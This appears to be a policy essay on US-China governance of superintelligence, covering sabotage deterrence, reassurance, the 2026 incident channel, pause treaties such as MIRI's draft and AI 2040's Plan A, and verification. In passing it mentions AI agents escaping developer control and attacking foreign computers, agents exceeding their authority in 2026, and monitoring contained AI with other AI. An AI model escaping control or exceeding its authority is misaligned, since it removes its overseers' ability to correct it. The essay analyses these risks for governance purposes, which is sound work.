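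Restraint can also have a negative value. A government that thinks its rival is secretly building superintelligence may expect to be dominated if it stops its own work. With *R* at −5 and *C* at 1, even the certainty of sabotage wouldn't deter it. MAIM therefore works only if each state believes the threat also restrains its rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project, and might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid an attack. If it refused to negotiate despite repeated warnings, other governments would at least learn how serious its intentions were. However, they would learn this late, when its project had become harder to attack.

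### From threats to an agreement

No government appears to have adopted MAIM as policy, though the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group affiliated with Hendrycks's organisation, has promoted a call for policymakers to carry out the strategy. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, there were no visible threats or acts of sabotage to stop AI progress. American chip controls slow China, but they don't deter a particular project, because Washington has not offered to lift them if China stays below some limit. Sabotage could be taking place in secret, but it can't deter a target that never discovers it.

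Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead to formal cooperation. A government that feared sabotage might allow inspections to show that its data centres were harmless, and rivals might accept limits on AI if they knew they could stop anyone who cheated. Abecassis objects that a state would need inspections to know when to threaten an attack, but would need the threat to obtain the inspections. It could obtain them by threatening other assets instead, but that would be much closer to blackmail, and the evidence it gained might be unreliable.

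Iran's nuclear programme provides some evidence for both sides. The Stuxnet worm delayed the programme, and in 2015 Iran agreed to inspections and limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The sanctions probably did more than Stuxnet to produce the agreement, and the promise of relief gave Iran a reason to comply. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded its programme again, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Force could delay the programme, but the limits lasted only while the American and Iranian governments both saw some benefit in them.

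A threat of sabotage might be more acceptable if states first agreed on the limit it enforces. In a 2023 article for TIME, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a strike could still start a war, but the target would know the rule beforehand, and the attackers would be enforcing a limit they had accepted themselves.

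Two of the three RAND critics have since worked on alternatives that rely less on threats. Karl Mueller co-wrote the "rideout" strategy of making countries more resilient to whatever AI brings. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, hoping that neither government would think it had to attack before the other reached superintelligence.

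## Reassurance, warning channels and shared safety research

A state that worries about being attacked can try to reassure its rival that it has little to fear. Confidence-building measures are practical ways to do this, such as emergency communication lines, advance notice of military exercises and visits by foreign observers. They don't require a government to give up weapons or slow its AI research, so they are easier to agree on than limits.

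### Why a signal has to cost something

A government that plans to dominate its neighbours has as much reason to call itself peaceful as one that doesn't, so the claim is no evidence of its intentions. A rival can learn about those intentions only from actions that a peaceful state would be more willing to take than an aggressive one, usually because the aggressive state would lose more by taking them.

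In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The announcement was more convincing than a speech about peace because it gave up tanks that a government planning a surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed. A state that wants to reassure its rival while continuing to build advanced AI can make fewer concessions of this kind.

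Partial reassurance can prevent a war. Suppose a country would lose 100 if a rival dominated it and 30 if it fought a preventive war. It should attack only if it puts the chance of domination above 30%. Say its estimate starts at 50%, and it then sees a signal that peaceful rivals send 90% of the time and aggressive ones 30%. Its estimate falls to 25%, so it has no reason to attack. If both kinds of rival send the signal equally often, the estimate stays at 50%.

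### The fear of being trampled

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this reasoning to a United States that might gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to trample anyone even if it would be easy. They argue that restraint would serve American interests because a preventive war would be terrible even for the winner. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

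The main obstacle is the commitment problem, since a promise made today has to hold after an enormous shift in power and perhaps a change of leaders. Patell and Guest add that power may also change the leaders who stay in office.

In their model, an American government sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it. The table shows the payoffs for an aggressive government that values domination at 100, a number chosen for illustration.

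| | It dominates its rival | It holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No signal | 100 | 0 |
| It has already spent 20 on a signal | 80 | −20 |
| It will lose 20 if it breaks its promise | 80 | 0 |
| It will lose 120 if it breaks its promise | −20 | 0 |

Money already spent doesn't affect the later choice, and it doesn't reveal intentions, because an aggressive government would also be willing to pay to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Only the largest penalty works, because it would make both kinds of government hold back, even though the rival still can't tell which kind it faces.

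Finding a penalty that large is hard because foreign governments would have lost their leverage and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

### What the United States could do alone

Patell and Guest consider several steps that the United States could begin soon.

| Step | How it might reassure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular diplomacy | Gives rivals repeated evidence of American aims and shows whether they feel reassured | Talk is cheap, and aims may change |
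| Writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | Models might refuse to help trample a country | Developers can't yet make models obey reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training |
| Chips that block threatening capabilities | Could take away some of the means of trampling | The technology may need several years, and a generally capable system could still help design weapons |
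| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Suggests peaceful intentions | Rivals may not notice, and the officials may change |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Makes it harder to hide AI-designed weapons from Congress | May suggest that such weapons are on the way |
| Stronger congressional control over first strikes and covert action | Raises the political price of an attack | A badly worded law could miss a brief attack by machines |

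They think each step would probably be inadequate alone, though several together might be enough.

They also examine three more speculative mechanisms. In the first, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. Losing them would be a real penalty, but AI might make the United States so rich that the loss hardly mattered, or strong enough to take the chips back.

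"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up much of the American arsenal, and both sides would have reason to fool their sensors. A missile that disables itself in another country's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location.

The third mechanism would automatically shut down important American assets, such as military data centres, after an American first strike. The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement had a similar "snapback" that restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to continue sanctions relief. A false alarm in the AI version could cripple a country that had done nothing wrong. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept constraints like these today.

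The steps available soon are therefore weak, while the stronger ones need new technology and political support that doesn't exist. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the present because rivals may doubt that AI could bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain that advantage, or that it would use the advantage to trample them. If a rival gives each of these a 50% chance, given the ones before, it puts its chance of being trampled at 12.5%, well below the 30% in the earlier example. Modest steps might keep that estimate low. But the first two doubts would shrink as an American breakthrough came closer, which is when reassurance would matter most.

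Restraint also does nothing to prevent loss of control. Even if the Chinese government fully trusted American intentions, it would still be in danger from an AI system that escaped its American developers' control.

### Sharing safety techniques

No state gains when another loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to help its rival avoid losing control. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

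There is a Cold War precedent for sharing safety ideas with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about it, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans just as an ordered one would. The Soviet Union developed its own locks, though it's unclear how much the American disclosure influenced them.

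Later American governments were less willing to share, and the engineering of a lock was much harder to share than the general idea. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. After 2001, some Pakistani officials, for their part, suspected that American equipment might contain a hidden off switch.

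Some AI safety research makes AI more capable, whereas a lock on a bomb doesn't make the bomb more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method, which later helped turn language models into popular products. An AI system that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to an army.

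Sharing a safety technique is worthwhile if the safety it adds outweighs the help it gives the rival in winning. Suppose two equally matched states are racing, and whichever wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. One state shares a technique that raises its rival's chance of winning from 50% to 55%.

- If the technique cuts the rival's risk of catastrophe from 15% to 10%, sharing pays when *C* is above about 1.5.
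- If it cuts the risk only to 14%, sharing pays when *C* is above about 7.7.

A government that thinks extinction far worse than defeat should share a good deal of safety information, even if that narrows its lead somewhat. Tests for dangerous behaviour, descriptions of accidents and procedures for shutting systems down seem like the best things to share, because they reveal relatively little about how to build a stronger model. But even a test can hint at what a laboratory's models can do, since a laboratory that asks how to detect an ability has probably seen signs of it.

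Sharing safety research could also make racing more attractive by making it less dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, faster safety research makes it easier for competitors to wait for each other.

### The first American-Chinese talks

At a summit in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to set up government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an American team led by the National Security Council and the State Department that concentrated on security risks. China treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as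 it had treated climate talks.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, but neither gave the other a way to check it. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy explains that nuclear secrecy and distrust make transparency hard to achieve soon. The promise also revealed little about either leader's intentions, since a leader who had never wanted to hand over the decision would give up nothing by making it. It did create a public commitment that later governments would have to break, openly or in secret, if they wanted to hand over the decision.

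No further official AI dialogue took place for about two years. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The Chinese announcement didn't mention the protocol.

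### The September agreement

During trade talks before Xi's visit to Washington that September, Bessent pressed for a way to report AI incidents. The White House published the results late on 25 September, and China published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both texts, which differ mainly in wording.

| | American account | Chinese account |
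| --- | --- | --- |
| New forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". This disagreement matters little because both texts commit the governments to a dialogue and a channel.

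A bigger weakness is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what would be serious enough to report or what a warning would contain. A government could delay calling until it had proof that an AI agent had escaped, and by then the agent might have attacked the other country's computers. Companies might also discover the problem before their government does. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons.

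Officials also disagreed about where the dialogue might lead. A Chinese spokesman linked it to global governance with a central role for the United Nations. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warning that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control.

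### From New York to Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest form of the sharing described above. He also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, and he offered no limits on AI development. The speech is evidence of what Washington wanted, but it does not show that China had agreed to it.

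Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding, so the public evidence for it is Bessent's account.

Bessent also described the arrangement in two ways. Reuters quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. Under either, an officer could approve a machine's plan without understanding it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.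 Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Military contacts were also growing. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that a working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between the two militaries. They were still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements within the US administration had slowed it. At the start of December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States did not want to strangle China or change its regime. By then it was unclear whether the AI dialogue's promised November session had taken place.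 Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What hotlines did in the Cold War

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link the following year. During the Six-Day War in 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft were flying to help the USS *Liberty*, a ship that Israeli forces had attacked. The Soviet Union might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the war.

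The link was less useful when a government had already decided what to do. In 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, and the invasion continued. The link also didn't stop the United States from raising its nuclear alert in 1973, when it feared that Soviet troops would enter another war in the Middle East.

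Agreements with specific rules did more to prevent accidents. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and required the two navies to review problems every year. Dangerous encounters became less common, although two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. The navies could tell whether a captain had broken the rules because both sides saw what happened, whereas an AI laboratory's mistakes are much easier to hide.

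China and the United States have had trouble reaching each other. They signed an agreement on maritime safety talks in 1998, but after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. This record supports their argument, and regular drills with the people who would answer the AI channel would be an inexpensive way to start.

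The closest precedent for that channel is a 1971 agreement that required the United States and the Soviet Union to warn each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. A similar rule for AI could require a warning whenever an agent escapes its developer's control and reaches foreign computers, which might keep the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If the escaped agent were a superintelligence, however, even an immediate and honest warning might come too late for either government to act on.

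## An agreed slowdown or halt

Hotlines and reassurance leave both countries free to keep building more capable AI. An agreement to slow down or stop would also address loss of control, a danger that trust between them would not remove. Such an agreement is much harder to reach because each government would have to give up something it thinks it needs.

### Kinds of restraint

In a unilateral pause, one country or company stops regardless of what the others do. This needs no negotiation, but it may not last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. 2026 estimates of China's lag would cut that to two or three months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project,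 is less pessimistic because he thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American progress would slow China's too. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he suggested that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

A conditional pause starts only if rivals also pause or AI reaches an agreed danger point. It is easier to promise because nobody has to stop right away, but the parties have to agree on what triggers it. A cap on capability lets development continue below a ceiling, which the parties can raise later. A moratorium until safety is shown stops development beyond a stated level and requires those who want to go further to prove that they can do so safely.

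### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a moratorium that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The two countries would try to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and would impose sanctions where that failed. Scher and colleagues expect that if the rest of the world did not join, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

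The draft treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), it takes. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models.

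Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take two to four years to perform 10^24 operations, but only a week or two to perform 10^22. The chip limit would slow down anyone trying to break the ban in secret, but would do little to stop unapproved medium-sized runs.

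The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods. Specialised systems, such as the software in self-driving cars, would remain legal.

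Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting a project working towards superintelligence. In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) listed destroying infrastructure among the possible penalties.

The draft leaves the conditions for ending the moratorium open to negotiation. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a field of alignment research with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Any further development might then happen in a single, globally monitored project. These conditions are demanding, and a government that wanted to keep the moratorium could always say that researchers had not met them.

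Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development well before AI becomes dangerous because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once someone has trained such a model, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes a slowdown in which AI development continues. It recommends this policy, which it calls Plan A, but doesn't predict it. In the scenario, the United States and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the American government makes only good choices in the scenario, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit.

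Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* and an independent review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, give dates for several of the stages.

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
| --- | --- |
| 2029 | The two countries begin to form a deal, declare their chips and halt large-scale AI research for about six months |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes in inspected data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together |
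| 2032 | Quotas limit how many chips and robots each country may have, with an American limit of 80 million robots |
| 2034 | Each country puts new data centres where its rival could seize them |
| 2035 | Progress pauses when AI matches the best human experts at almost every task |
| 2038 | Alignment has become a mature science |
| 2040 | Governments give trusted AI systems control of matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

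The plan centres on a long pause at expert level. Companies would keep the expert-level systems in guarded data centres, monitor them with other AI systems, and use them to work on alignment. The AI Futures Project thinks such precautions could contain an AI as capable as the best humans but not a superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox say the pause could continue indefinitely if the alignment research failed.

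The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would require companies to publish nearly all their research, including algorithms, code and records of experiments. They would keep model weights, some training data and a few other details secret. This is meant to give companies little reason to look for dangerous new methods, since competitors would see them at once, and to let outside researchers check whether companies' safety claims are true.

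To protect the weights, each research data centre could send out no more than about one megabyte a second, and the public could read a copy of everything it sent. Astral Codex Ten writes that stealing the weights over such a connection would take decades. That must assume enormous models, because a model with a trillion parameters is roughly one terabyte and would take about 12 days to steal. For models of that size, the protection would come mostly from people noticing the theft.

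The plan is meant to ensure that neither country gains by cheating. Both governments would trace existing chips and control the supply of new ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave a secret project to compete using the rest. The most unusual measure, "mutually assured compute destruction", would have China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize China's data centres, and China would destroy the chips so that the United States could not use them. The reverse would happen in Mongolia, so neither country could use the new chips to race.

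Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

They prefer this plan to a long halt because they expect a halt to collapse within about a decade and think more capable AI would help researchers solve alignment. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes them as saying that someone who doubts both points should prefer a halt. A treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. With a 1% annual chance of collapse, those figures rise to 90% and 74%. Kokotajlo isn't sure that a decade is enough time to solve alignment, so Plan A could also need a treaty that lasts longer than he expects.

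### MacAskill's convention

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, a research organisation, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a much shorter pause. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier development for one month when an intelligence explosion appeared to be starting. It would use that month to hold an international convention on how to govern what came next. MacAskill said he didn't currently plan to develop the idea further.

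A panel of leading experts would decide when to begin, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. Ideally they would act before AI posed a serious risk of takeover and before one country became far more powerful than the others. But they would wait until political leaders could see that an intelligence explosion was near and AI systems were good enough to help with the negotiations.

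Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal model weights or take other aggressive action. MacAskill mainly has China and some European countries in mind. The delegates would help draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably still make the final decisions, much as it wrote most of the United Nations Charter.

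One month is very little time for all this. The San Francisco conference that completed the Charter took two months in 1945, and the great powers had agreed on a draft the previous autumn. MacAskill expects governments and think tanks to prepare much of the work beforehand, and thinks the convention could extend the pause. The United States might also lose more than he assumed. If China didn't join, a one-month pause would use up a third to a half of a two- or three-month lead.

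In reply to the objection that a leading country would never stop, MacAskill argues that a pause could protect it from theft, interrupted supplies or a pre-emptive attack. He also thinks its leaders might be uneasy about an intelligence explosion that could remove them from power. But the treaties might have little force if the United States soon became strong enough to ignore them. A commenter on the note worried that governments might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect dangers that built up gradually.

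### Will the other side cheat?

The people who propose these agreements don't expect the United States and China to trust each other. The AI Futures Project argues that a secret project would have to stay hidden and also progress fast enough to matter, and it puts the chance of both at less than 10% in its scenario. A reader of its blog replied that China might sign mainly to slow the United States down, in which case it would gain even if its secret project failed.

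That is a good reason not to judge the deal only by the secret project's chance of success. But discovery would hurt China, because the United States would probably start racing again with more chips than China has. China would want the deal because it slows the United States, and cheating would put that benefit at risk for a small chance of winning outright. Whether cheating is worth the risk depends on how likely inspectors are to notice it, and how quickly.

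### Will better algorithms defeat the limits?

Better algorithms weaken limits on chips just as they weaken deterrence. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate at which the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues, their limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually, ordinary home computers would become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

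Plan A has the same problem. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, then in less than four years a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would be able to do what all the country's chips could do at the start. The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but this estimate depends on slowing the improvement of algorithms.

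MIRI's proposal would ban the research, while Plan A would discourage companies from finding new algorithms and have most progress come from using more chips. Plan A would also publish the algorithms that companies did find. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders. Keeping researchers inside sealed data centres might reduce this to 14%, but the AI Futures Project still prefers publication because it fears badly informed regulation more than secret projects.

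In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread, a critic argued that publication would help someone find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict such knowledge much as the United States restricts knowledge of nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo answered that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. Restraint would then depend on both governments fearing a loss of control enough to hold back even when nobody could catch them.

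### What happens when the deal ends?

If most progress under Plan A came from adding chips, the world would have far more of them when the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a new race might begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and would therefore go faster. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls these chips "dry tinder". He argues that if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the deal could cause one.

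Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to prevent this, but it would have to work when the two countries were close to war. *Plan A by AI 2040* reaches no conclusion about how reliable it would be. It also doubts that speed is the main danger, because the new race would begin with better knowledge of alignment. The race could be faster and still begin with that advantage, so the danger depends on whether alignment research advances enough during the deal to make up for the extra chips. Another option is to limit the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which one participant in the discussion thread thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

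MIRI's treaty would also leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI. Scher and colleagues accept that a country that left the treaty could then move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could delay such a country by a decade or more, but would sacrifice far more of AI's benefits.

### Lost benefits and new powers

A halt would delay whatever good superintelligence could do. Astral Codex Ten adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to dangers AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. About 60 million people die each year, so on the extreme assumption that superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would lead to about 600 million deaths. If the delay reduced the risk of extinction by eight percentage points, it would still save slightly more lives than that on average,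 without counting future generations. If it reduced the risk by only one point, going ahead would save more lives by the same calculation.

Plan A would give up much less than a full halt. It forecasts that the economy would roughly double every year in the 2030s and that only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by 2036–37. The reviewer expects growth of 30–60% a year under the restrictions he thinks likely, which would still be faster than any large economy has grown. These forecasts depend on AI being about as powerful as Plan A assumes. If AI is much less powerful, there is less to gain from developing it quickly, but also less reason for a treaty.

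The powers needed to enforce a halt are themselves dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. The *Plan A by AI 2040* review argues that cutting the pace of AI research to a tenth would take "fairly massive and intrusive" surveillance, partly because nobody could draw a clear line between forbidden research and ordinary computer science. If algorithms kept improving, these powers would have to grow, and governments might eventually want to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues say such monitoring would be wrong even if it worked, which is one of their reasons for banning the research early.

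### Two treaties from 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Without a limit, each side would probably have responded to the other's interceptors by building more warheads, which were cheaper. The treaty was easier to agree on because missile defense was of doubtful value and neither side had spent much on it yet. The Soviet Union had only a small system around Moscow, the United States was still building its first, and neither system could have stopped a large attack.

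Cheating was also slow and visible, because a national missile defence needs huge radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in a place the treaty didn't allow. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it had come to want defences against countries such as North Korea.

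The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a few weeks before the ABM Treaty. Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones. The convention banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

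The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Genetic engineering emerged as the convention was taking shape, so the weapons became more promising soon after countries agreed to give them up. American disarmament may also have made a secret Soviet programme more valuable.

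Like an ABM radar, a large data centre is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. Research on algorithms is more like Soviet biological weapons research, because a small group can do it in an ordinary building and explain it as something harmless. This supports both the AI Futures Project's view that chips are the easiest thing to control and MIRI's view that controlling chips isn't enough. The incentives to agree are weaker than they were for biological weapons or missile defence. American leaders thought biological weapons were of little use, and the American and Soviet governments came to doubt missile defence, but the American and Chinese governments now think AI is extremely valuable. Fear of losing control could change these incentives, but leaders may not feel it strongly until they are close to superintelligence, when they would have the most to gain from cheating.

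### Who wants to slow down?

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. In a poll of 2,000 American adults for the institute, 64% said superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never be built, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The poll is good evidence that unregulated racing is unpopular, but weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because it is easy to agree that something should be safe when the question doesn't mention inspections, lost income or China.

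Support from companies is more qualified. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Admitting evaluators doesn't slow development, though it might make a later slowdown easier to verify. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies to strongly oppose Plan A, since it would make them publish their most valuable secrets.

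The governments are further from agreeing to a slowdown. Trump vowed later that September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. China has not offered to slow down either, and neither country's account of their agreement that month includes a limit on development. China might have more to gain from a deal, because it is behind and an enforced deal would put the two countries level. That also makes a deal hard to sell in Washington. The AI Futures Project assumes wise leadership there and doesn't explain how it would come about.

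Axios' *First look* (2026) lists a deadlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles facing Kokotajlo and his colleagues, and quotes Kokotajlo as saying that it is still worth recommending "what would actually be good". They hope that a crisis will change what governments are willing to do, and that a detailed plan will be ready when it does. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He thinks an intelligence explosion is plausible enough to justify preparing a moratorium and a verifiable deal with China now. The crises so far have not been enough. After AI agents exceeded their authority in the summer of 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about such incidents, but not to stop building the systems that could cause them.

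## Verifying limits on AI development

The United States and China are unlikely to limit their most advanced AI without verification, meaning ways to check that the other side is complying. A limit that nobody can check mainly restrains the countries that keep their promises, so which limits are worth negotiating depends partly on how well they can be verified.

### What a verifier has to find out

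*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that a country's chips did the work it declared, and that this work followed the rules. The verifier also has to confirm that the country did no undeclared work, in either known or hidden data centres.

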